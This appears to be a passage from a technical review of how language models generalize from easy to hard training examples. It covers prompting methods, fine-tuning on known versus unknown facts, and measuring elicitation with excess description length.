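Both scores fall gradually, which suggests that errors build up. Between 4 and 12 words, each additional word lowers accuracy by a relative 11% or so with chain-of-thought prompting and about 3% with least-to-most. Most of the remaining mistakes happen when the model joins letters. In one case, it tried to add "w" to "dte" but still got "dte". Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight demonstrations instead of two raised accuracy on 12 words to only 38.4%.

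The difference was even larger on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. On commands with long action sequences, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought. Much of this success was due to the researchers, who wrote demonstrations of how to split a command and another 14 meant to cover the full command language.

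Word problems are harder to split up. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues used a single two-step demonstration about how many apples two girls have together.

| Steps in the GSM8K solution | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Least-to-most prompting helped only with the longest problems, where it raised accuracy by about six points. Over all problems it reached 62.4%, below the 66.6% that Fu and colleagues got from the same model with eight complex demonstrations. But ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with one two-step example solved 39% of the problems with five or more steps, so a very easy demonstration was enough for many of them.

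Zhou and colleagues found that when a person split up the GSM8K problems the model had failed, it could solve almost all of them. Finding the steps was therefore harder for the model than carrying them out. This limits the method's use for questions that are hard to label, because people who can't answer such a question may not know how to split it either. Demonstrations of splitting also transfer poorly between subjects. Examples of splitting math word problems did not help the model split questions like those in StrategyQA.

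### Questions that require recalled facts

Exam questions rarely supply all the facts, so a model has to recall facts as well as combine them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test with 20 two-hop questions, which require one fact to find a linking item and a second fact about that item, as in the chain from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo to Italy. Together, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly. A typical mistake was to stop at the linking item, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

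The exact rate is uncertain with 20 questions, but larger studies find the same problem. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong. Press and colleagues had found this gap in GPT-3, and the 2025 paper confirms it in newer models, including Llama 3. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the linking item internally but fail to use it in their later layers.

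These failures do not fit any of the three causes well. The facts are not missing, the questions take only two steps, and nobody trained the models on shorter chains for this test. A more likely cause is that a model answering immediately has to complete both steps in one pass through its layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions immediately. As the number of hops increased, the number of layers needed grew linearly and the training data needed grew exponentially. Training on easier questions first reduced the data needed, but not enough to remove the problem.

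Writing down the linking item turns the second hop into a one-fact question, much like adding a conclusion to the list of facts in ProofWriter. In tests without written reasoning, such as those of Hase and colleagues on ARC and MMLU, the model can't do this, so it could fail a hard question even if it knew all the facts and easy supervision had worked as intended.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

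*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training method affects how well models handle problems that need more reasoning steps. The researchers trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on generated problems with 1 to 5 steps, then tested them on problems with up to 18. In a five-step problem, Alexander has 20 litres of milk, 16 more than Matthew, so Matthew has 4. Olivia has 19 more than Matthew (23), and Ava has 12 fewer than Olivia (11). Ava then receives 10 more (21), and Emma has 4 more than Ava, so Emma has 25.

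The researchers trained the model with GRPO, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
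| Qwen3-0.6B | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

Mordig and colleagues did not train any models on the longer problems, so the SGR is unknown. But a model trained on them couldn't score more than 100%, so we can calculate a minimum SGR. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama on 11 to 18 steps, the SGR is at least (87 − 44) / (100 − 44) = 77%. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it is at least 85% on six steps but only at least 25% on 11 to 18, where the true value could be much higher.

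None of the four models' accuracy drops sharply just past the training depth, so the models probably didn't learn a shortcut that only works up to five steps. A constant error rate per step doesn't fully explain the decline either. If any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, the larger Llama's scores imply an error rate of about 1% per step or less at every length, while the smaller one's rate rises from about 2% in five-step problems to 5% in ten-step ones and 9% in the longest. Longer problems mention more people and numbers, which may make each step harder for a small model.

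The order of the training problems made no consistent difference. Starting with one-step problems and working up to five-step ones gave about the same results as mixing them at random.

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions was less reliable than GRPO and sometimes lowered accuracy on harder problems below the zero-shot score. This happened both when the models had to add up the possessions of more people and when they had to work out who was lying in a larger group. Mordig and colleagues suspect that the models memorised the structure of the training problems. But they used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and updated all the weights in GRPO, so part of the difference may come from the number of weights they trained.

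*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* avoids this difference because every method in it updates all the weights. In its problems, the model must find the shortest time needed to finish a task when some steps can run in parallel. For example, to mow a lawn, a person gets out the mower (5 minutes), checks the fuel (5) and the parts (15) at the same time, starts the engine (5), and mows (60). The shortest time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

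Plain supervised fine-tuning, which used final answers without reasoning, was the only method that did not improve results on harder plans. Supervised training on correct solutions from a larger model did improve them, as did supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, so this kind of transfer did not require reinforcement learning.

Mordig and colleagues' written solutions also contained reasoning, but fine-tuning on them sometimes made performance worse. This may be because those solutions followed a fixed template, whereas language models wrote the solutions to the planning problems. Kordi and colleagues had the same problem when fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions. Fine-tuning one copy of a model on template solutions and another on the model's own solutions to the same easy problems would test this explanation.

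The method that scores higher at the reasoning depth used in training does not always generalize better. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares training methods on generated logic problems with Qwen3-4B, which initially solved 34% of them. Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs raised this to 97% on new problems of the same kind, and reinforcement learning raised it to 90%. But only reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the model's average on eight other benchmarks.

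Training only on deep problems can create a shortcut too. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) reports that this training helped little with deep proofs, hurt performance on short ones, and made models answer too often that a conclusion could not be derived. In all three model families tested, every training mixture that included short proofs avoided this failure. On FLD×2, a separate collection of generated deduction problems, models trained only on short proofs scored 0.62, well above those trained only on deep proofs. Part of that advantage came from the larger number of irrelevant statements in the short problems, but without any irrelevant statements, short-proof training still scored 0.54, well above deep-proof training.

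## Fine-tuning on well-known and obscure facts

Trivia questions require the model to recall facts, whereas the deduction problems supplied every fact in the prompt and required reasoning. A trivia question can count as easy either because the fact is popular, and so appeared often in the pretraining data, or because the model already answers it correctly in tests. Two studies from 2024 used these two measures of difficulty, and in both the hardest facts were the worst training data.

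### Popular and obscure facts

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the more popular or the less popular half of a set of questions. For PopQA and EntityQuestions, two collections of short factual questions, they measured popularity by the Wikipedia page count of the question's subject. For the history questions in MMLU, they used the pretrained model's loss instead.

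Popular and obscure questions may also differ in subject matter, so Ghosal and colleagues built a controlled version of PopQA. It has three kinds of question (country, sport and occupation), and all training questions of the same kind share one answer. "In what country is Chrysler?" (page count 55,586) is in the popular half and "In what country is Robinson?" (142) is in the obscure half, and the answer to both is the USA. The test questions all have other answers, so a model that has only learned to answer "USA" gets none of them right. Accuracy was 20.1% zero-shot, 37.4% after training on the obscure half and 44.5% after training on the popular half.

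With the obscure half as the hard-trained comparison, the SGR is (44.5 − 20.1) / (37.4 − 20.1) = 141%, although the test includes questions of all popularity levels. The model trained on well-known facts had its largest advantage on obscure questions. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test, and the gap widened as Ghosal and colleagues added less popular questions. A match between training and test data therefore cannot explain the result, since it would have helped the model trained on obscure facts most on obscure questions.

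On the full datasets, the popular half was ahead by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. On MMLU history, Llama scored 61.4% when fine-tuned on the half it found easiest, 58.8% on all the data and 55.6% on the other half. A random half did only slightly worse than the popular half on PopQA and EntityQuestions, so a moderate share of popular facts seems to prevent most of the damage from fine-tuning on obscure ones.

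### How obscure facts could suppress stored ones

Ghosal and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on obscure facts trains the model to ignore the name in the question. Suppose the model is trained on a question about the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. It can produce "actor" either by using stored information about Wallock or by giving a common answer to questions about occupations. If it has stored little about Wallock, giving a common answer is more reliable, and training strengthens that tendency.

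They analyse this in a transformer with a single layer, where the score of an answer *a* is

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,S(a) + (1-\alpha)\,R(a)$$

Here *α* is the share of attention on the name, *S*(*a*) is how strongly the name points to answer *a*, and *R*(*a*) is how strongly the type of question does. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a little-known philosopher's name gives "philosopher" a score of 2 and the word "occupation" gives "actor" a score of 1. At *α* = 0.5, "philosopher" scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.5. If training lowers *α* to 0.3, "actor" scores higher, by 0.7 to 0.6, although the model's stored association has not changed. If the philosopher were famous and the name gave a score of 6, "philosopher" would still score higher, by 1.8 to 0.7. This would explain why training on obscure facts does the most harm to the model's answers about other obscure facts.

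Ghosal and colleagues prove that a training step on a weakly stored fact can lower *α* for every name in the same type of question, while a step on a strongly stored fact can raise it. In Llama-7B, attention to the name was lower after training on the obscure half. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because they did not test whether restoring the attention would bring back the right answers.

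### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Popularity is only a rough guide to what a given model has stored. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by giving PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each EntityQuestions item in ten prompts, each with a different set of four demonstrations. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per item to sort the facts into four categories.

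| Category | Correct answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

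Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for 50 passes on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and then declined as it learned the rest. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at the peak but a large difference after 50 passes.

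A linear formula describes the effect well (*R*² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half of the facts are unknown, learning them all costs about 4 points. The measured accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after 50 passes. The subjects and answers in the test set did not appear in training, so the model was losing answers it could have given before.

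The harm also spread to question types absent from the training data, with coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. The one-layer analysis by Ghosal and colleagues doesn't predict this, because in that analysis the damage stays within one question type.

Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model answered. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so abstaining removed some correct answers along with many wrong ones.

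### The best category to train on

The best-known facts were not the best training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on 6,142 facts from each of the four categories and tested each model on all four. Every column except the last gives accuracy at the best point in training.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown | All, after 50 passes |
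|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 41.8% |

The model trained on highly known facts scored 10 points lower on maybe-known questions than the one trained on maybe-known facts. On weakly known questions, whether easy supervision matched hard supervision depended on how long training lasted. With shorter training, the model trained on highly known facts did as well as the one trained on weakly known facts (9.0% against 8.6%). After 50 passes, the model trained on weakly known facts got 17.2% of these questions right, twice as many as the other model, but its accuracy on highly known questions fell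 to 73.5%.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for partly known facts in Llama models. The researchers sorted facts about locations into five levels by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly, and trained on 1,920 facts from one level at a time. The accuracies are averages that weight the five test levels equally.

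| Correct before training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B, topics not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 40.8% | 46.2% |
| Up to 25% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 53.7% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 51.0% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 50.3% |

Unlike the grid of Kordi and colleagues, this study also includes scores for training and testing at the same level. On facts that Llama-3-8B had completed correctly up to 25% of the time, the model scored 40.1% after training on facts at that level, 24.3% after training on the best-known facts, and 16.1% after training on facts it had never got right. Training on hard facts was therefore much better than training on easy ones, as long as the model could sometimes recall the hard facts beforehand. This may resolve the apparent conflict with Ghosal and colleagues, whose obscure half probably mixed rarely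 recalled facts with many that the model did not know at all. On topics absent from training, the advantage of training on rarely recalled facts over the best-known ones shrank from 16 points to 6, so much of it was specific to the topic.

The amount of data also matters. In one series of runs with 240 facts, Llama-3-8B scored 55.3% after training on facts it had never got right and 54.0% after training on the best-known ones. With 1,920 facts, the scores were 45.0% and 55.2%. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on only 160 questions, so any unknown facts in their hard set probably did little harm.

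### Lost facts or lost access

Worked examples in the prompt can undo much of the damage from fine-tuning on unknown facts, which suggests that the model still has the facts. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. On new questions, the model trained on known facts scored 40.3% and the one trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%. With worked examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%. This comparison somewhat favours the model trained on unknown facts, because Gong and colleagues reported whichever of three prompts suited that model best. After training on MMLU questions, the same kind of prompt widened the gap from about 3 points to 13, and they have no firm explanation for this.

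More recent experiments point to a different cause from the one Ghosal and colleagues proposed. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training fell to 78%, compared with 96% after training on known facts alone. When they updated only the attention layers, accuracy stayed at 93% and the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. If the harm came mainly from shifts in attention, training only those layers should still have been able to cause it.

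Kaplan and colleagues also taught the model invented facts. When the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, the model forgot facts about real cities, but when the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. They conclude that new facts overwrite similar stored ones. If the model forgot because it had learned to ignore names, the codes should have caused forgetting too. Both explanations may still be right, because the experiments differed. Ghosal and colleagues used true but obscure facts and stopped training early, whereas Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned the new facts.

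Training on known facts does not always lead to higher scores. In *KA2L* (2026), three of four models scored higher on every measure after training on 5,000 unknown items than after training on 5,000 known ones. But these measures compare the wording or meaning of an answer with a reference text, so a fluent wrong answer can score well.

Much stronger models have usually stored obscure facts but fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more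 than 25. Unknown facts, which did the most damage in the fine-tuning experiments, may therefore be rare for such models, at least among facts found in Wikipedia.

### How quickly a model learns a fact

Prior knowledge also predicts how fast a model learns new facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one of 50 answers sampled before training was correct. The model needed 2.9 passes on average to learn these codes and 11.4 to learn the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98% of the latent codes and 70% of the others.

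Other influences, such as how often a code appears in medical articles, explain part of this difference. After adjusting for them, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimated a hazard ratio of 2.7. Averaged over the whole training run, the model was about 2.7 times as likely to next learn a code it had latent knowledge of as one it did not.

In a second experiment, they trained the model on 400 gene-related codes and tested it on others. Of the 379 codes that the model had neither known before nor seen in training, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point, and it had latent knowledge of most of those. It also lost 24 of the 43 codes it had known at the start, at least temporarily, and was much more likely to lose those left out of training. A single right or wrong answer after any of the 20 passes counted as a gain or loss, so some of these changes may be random fluctuation.

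### Why recall says little about reasoning

On recall questions, fairly easy supervision works well, and the best training facts are those the model gets right some of the time. Very hard supervision fails because the facts are isolated. Learning where Benedict is located does not help a model name the capital of Toledo District, so training can improve its answers to new questions only by making stored facts easier to recall. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, no choice of training data raised accuracy on unknown test questions above 3.2%.

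A long arithmetic problem is hard for a different reason than an obscure fact, because the model may be able to do every step and still fail to combine them. Practice on one such problem can teach a procedure that works on the next. A written solution also breaks the answer into steps the model can follow, whereas an obscure name gives no clue to the right answer. This may be why fine-tuning on hard GSM8K problems helped Llama-2-70b twice as much as fine-tuning on easy ones. Hard questions with answers but no reasoning could be closer to unknown facts, because the model may only be able to memorise the answers, but none of these studies tested that.

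Exam questions often require both recall and reasoning, as in StrategyQA, but many ARC and MMLU questions depend largely on knowing a term or a law. Results from trivia are most likely to carry over to these questions, as they did for MMLU history. Even for these questions, obscurity is a poor proxy for the difficulty that makes labels scarce, because anyone can check an obscure fact in an encyclopedia.

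## Whether easy supervision teaches or elicits

Easy questions can raise a model's score on harder ones even if they contain none of the material the harder ones require. Hase and colleagues explain such gains by elicitation, the hypothesis that a few easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model acquired in pretraining, and do so about equally well for easy and hard questions. The ability could come from pretraining without easy examples being enough to bring it out on hard questions, for example if a model knew enough to answer them but used that knowledge only after seeing hard examples.

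### Rival explanations

When ten high-school examples improve Llama-2-70b's answers to college questions, the model may have learned only the answer format. Rambling could not lower its score, because only the probabilities of the four options counted. But without examples, the model may favour an option because its wording is common in ordinary text, whereas examples show that the word after "Answer:" should answer a quiz question.

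The model may also have learned a general habit of answering correctly. Web text contains jokes, careless quizzes and pupils' mistakes, so the most likely continuation of a question is not always the right answer. After ten right answers, the eleventh is likely to be right too, whatever the subject. Hase and colleagues conjecture that easy examples encourage a model to rely on internal representations of whether a statement is true, which should work the same way at every level of difficulty.

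A narrower kind of elicitation would depend on the subject. High-school physics questions might make the model's physics knowledge easier to reach without helping it with chemistry. The examples might instead teach a skill the model had not learned in pretraining, such as a way of setting up equations. Hase and colleagues say they do not conclude from their results that this happened.

These explanations overlap, since a model that picks up a format or a habit of answering correctly is also using abilities it already had. The distinction still matters to developers because it affects what training data they need. If the model needs only the format, ten trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is, would be enough, and there is no reason to pay for labelled high-school physics questions. But if the model is learning new skills, ten easy questions will not be enough once the hard questions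 require something it has never learned.

### Prompts that show only the format

Hase and colleagues tested the format explanation with questions too simple to teach anything. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions and 40 yes/no questions. One question was what people use to wash dishes (broom, shovel, soap or hammer), and another was whether you can sweep the floor with a broom. The researchers put ten of the multiple-choice questions before each college question from MMLU and eight of the yes/no questions before each hard StrategyQA question. They averaged the results over five such prompts and compared them with those for ordinary easy and hard examples. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral answered without written reasoning.

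Trivial, easy and hard examples gave different scores, so the format was not all that mattered. In three of four comparisons, the best kind of example beat the others at the 5% significance level. Choosing the best prompt before testing its lead makes a significant result somewhat more likely, but three out of four is more than chance would usually produce.

Format therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, but it could still explain most of it. Suppose trivial questions recovered 60% of the supervision gap and high-school questions recovered 97%. The difference could be statistically significant, and format would still account for more than half of the gain. The share that trivial questions recover is more useful than the p-value, and papers should report it with every SGR.

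The trivial questions are about cheese and brooms, so a model may do worse with them because they lack science content rather than because they are easy. Their answers are all correct, so they could encourage the model to answer correctly as well as show it the format. Isolating the effect of the format would require prompts with random answers, which kept most of the benefit of correct answers in earlier experiments with weaker models.

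Llama-2-70b did not generalize at all from hard StrategyQA examples, which Hase and colleagues cite as evidence that the format is not enough. But if examples elicit knowledge regardless of their difficulty, hard ones should work as well as easy ones. The balance of answers may explain this failure, because a prompt with six "no" answers out of eight could push the model towards "no". Without such an explanation, the result counts against both the format account and this elicitation hypothesis.

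Hase and colleagues ran this test on MMLU and StrategyQA but not on GSM8K, where the very low zero-shot score suggests that format matters most. Running it there with eight problems as simple as "one apple plus one apple", each with a written step, would show how much the format matters.

### Measuring what a model learns in bits

Zero-shot accuracy cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but does not use it, because both may start at chance. How fast they improve with training is more informative. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) quantify this idea as excess description length (EDL), the amount of generally useful information a model takes from its training answers.

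The calculation starts from description length, which is the number of bits needed to send all the training answers to someone who has the same questions and the same model, if both sides retrain the model after each answer. Further passes through the data add no bits, because the receiver already has all the answers.

The total cost includes bits that taught the model something and bits that it will need again for every new question. To remove the second part, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new questions:

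$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the number of bits it takes to encode answer *i* with the model before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of training questions, and *L*_test is the average number of bits per answer it takes to encode answers to new questions of the same kind with the final model.

Suppose two models train on the same eight four-option questions. One already has the necessary skill and the other does not, but both begin by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer. The numbers below are made-up losses in bits.

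| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the skill | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Model without the skill | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |

Both models finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 71% for the right answer. The EDL is 6 − 8 × 0.5 = 2 bits for the model with the skill and 13 − 8 × 0.5 = 9 bits for the one without it. The model without the skill needed more than four times as much information to reach the same loss.

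The two models also differ in how EDL per question changes with more training. After four questions, the model with the skill has a test loss of 0.5 bits and an EDL of 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, or 0.5 per question. After eight, this falls to 0.25 per question, because the later questions add nothing to the total. The other model's test loss is still 2 bits after four questions, so its EDL is 8 − 4 × 2 = 0. After eight, its EDL has risen to about 1.1 bits per question. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in EDL per example as the sign of elicitation and an initial rise as the sign of teaching.

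Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero, because each answer takes 2 bits to encode both before and after training. A model may memorise them all, but that does not help it with new questions. EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse on new questions, which may happen after too many passes through a small dataset.

#### When the trend misleads

Teaching produces a rise only while the model is still missing much of the subject. Donoway and colleagues work this out for a subject with *K* separate ideas, each of which the model learns from a single example. If knowing an idea saves Δ bits, then

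$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \frac{\Delta}{u}\left(1-(1+u)\,e^{-u}\right), \qquad u = \frac{n}{K}$$

With 100 ideas and a saving of 2 bits each, the EDL per example is about 0.18 bits after 20 examples, peaks at 0.60 after about 179, and falls to 0.20 by 1,000. A researcher whose smallest training set had 200 examples would see only the fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

Learning the format can cause the same mistake. A model picks up a new format from a few examples, so the EDL per example may drop at first even if the model then has to learn the subject from scratch. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens, or teaching the format separately first. A lower learning rate means the early answers take more bits to encode, which can raise the EDL even if the model ends up equally good, so comparisons are fair only between runs with the same training recipe.

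#### How a few bits can be enough

A model that already has the relevant abilities needs little information to select the right one. If it could interpret a task in eight ways, three bits are enough to identify the right interpretation, which then applies to every later question. A model that lacks the ability must instead learn it from the answers.

Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that one yes/no label can supply far more than one bit about the underlying rule. A surprising label can do this. If seven of eight equally likely readings imply "no" and only one implies "yes", then a "yes" supplies three bits and identifies the correct reading. But a "no" is much more likely and supplies little, so the average is only about 0.54 bits. They also state that a label with low entropy can share many bits with the rule on average, which is wrong because the information two variables share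 never exceeds the entropy of either. A single example can therefore unlock an ability if it happens to be informative enough, but a typical yes/no answer supplies too little information to do so.

The same arithmetic applies to the experiments of Hase and colleagues. For a model that starts by guessing, the answers to ten four-option questions carry about 20 bits and 160 answers carry about 320, far too little to specify college physics and chemistry. The questions contain more text, and the worked solutions for GSM8K contain much more. The argument is therefore strongest for ARC and MMLU, where it makes it very unlikely that the models learned the subject from the training answers.

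### Experiments on teaching and elicitation

*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large part of its achievable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

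The best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference comes from experiments in which researchers change what a model knows. Donoway and colleagues taught a model to multiply using operator notation before training it on the target task. Without that first step, training on the target task had looked like teaching. With it, training looked like elicitation, and the amount of information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Comparing a large model with a small one would be weaker evidence, because they differ in much more than what they know.

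Donoway and colleagues also randomly shuffled the labels in their experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the EDL fell to almost zero. This confirms that EDL does not simply reflect how long a model has trained.

#### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit what a model can learn is to train only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several model families, sizes and subjects.

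A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is less than the text of a short paragraph. That is too little to hold much knowledge of any subject, but it is enough to hold a change of format. The recovered share is a ratio like the SGR, so it has the same weakness when the pretrained model scores badly for superficial reasons. On GSM8K, for example, Llama-2-70b went from 4.8% zero-shot to 52.6% after QLoRA training on 160 problems of mixed difficulty. Recovering half of that gap would mean scoring 28.7%, and a few parameters might achieve that mainly by making the model finish with a number in the right place.

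A small share of changed parameters is much weaker evidence of elicitation than a small number. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, froze networks with random weights and trained only small low-rank matrices added to them, as in LoRA. These networks reached 96% to 100% of the performance of fully trained ones while training between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters. A random network has no knowledge to elicit, so the small matrices must have learned the tasks. The largest model had 900 million parameters, so even 0.5% of them would be 4.5 million.

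The case for elicitation on ARC and MMLU is that the training answers contain few bits of information, not that the QLoRA adapters are small. Hase and colleagues used adapters in every layer, and the rank-16 adapter for a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 trainable parameters.

Donoway and colleagues find that an adapter's capacity matters when there is more to learn. Small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the EDL passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They have no theory that explains these values. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hase and colleagues trained at least 262,144 parameters on 320 bits of answers, which is about 0.001 bits per parameter or less, so limited capacity probably did not hold back either the easy-trained or the hard-trained model.

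*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports that training a random subset of a model's weights works about as well as LoRA with a similar number of trainable parameters. How many parameters are trained seems to matter more than which ones, so the random choice of parameters is less surprising than it sounds.

Small changes can also bring out long reasoning. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of a full fine-tune. This makes it more plausible that a model could have most of the skills for hard problems before anyone trains it to use them.

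### Elicitation and transfer across difficulty

None of these experiments shows that easy examples bring out the ability to answer hard questions. EDL assumes that the training and test questions are of the same kind. If the skilled model in the example above trained on eight easy questions and then needed 1.5 bits per answer on hard ones, the formula would give 6 − 8 × 1.5 = −6 bits. The result would be negative because hard questions take more bits per answer, not because the model had forgotten anything.

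An average over mixed questions can also hide a lack of transfer. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction *π* of the questions lowers the average loss by *π*Δ. If 80% of a test is easy and training saves one bit on each easy question, the average loss falls by 0.8 bits even if the loss on the hard questions stays the same.

Studies that train on one level of difficulty and test on another give more direct evidence. They support the view that easy supervision elicits what a model already knows more than the view that the difficulty of the training questions doesn't matter. Training on third-grade questions helped with college questions, but for Llama-2-70b it recovered only 57% of the gap, compared with 97% for high-school questions. The results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because fine-tuning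 on easy questions often failed to help with much harder ones and sometimes lowered scores below zero-shot.

Both results fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which easy examples bring out a way of answering that suits easy questions. On GSM8K, this could be the habit of stopping after two or three steps. Easy supervision would then fall short even though the model still had the knowledge and a hard example would bring it out.

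Conversely, a high SGR is possible without elicitation. When RoBERTa was trained on deduction problems of up to three steps, it probably learned a procedure it did not have before, and the procedure also worked on five-step problems.

No such procedure exists for isolated facts, so the model cannot answer a question that needs a fact it never stored, however well the examples work.

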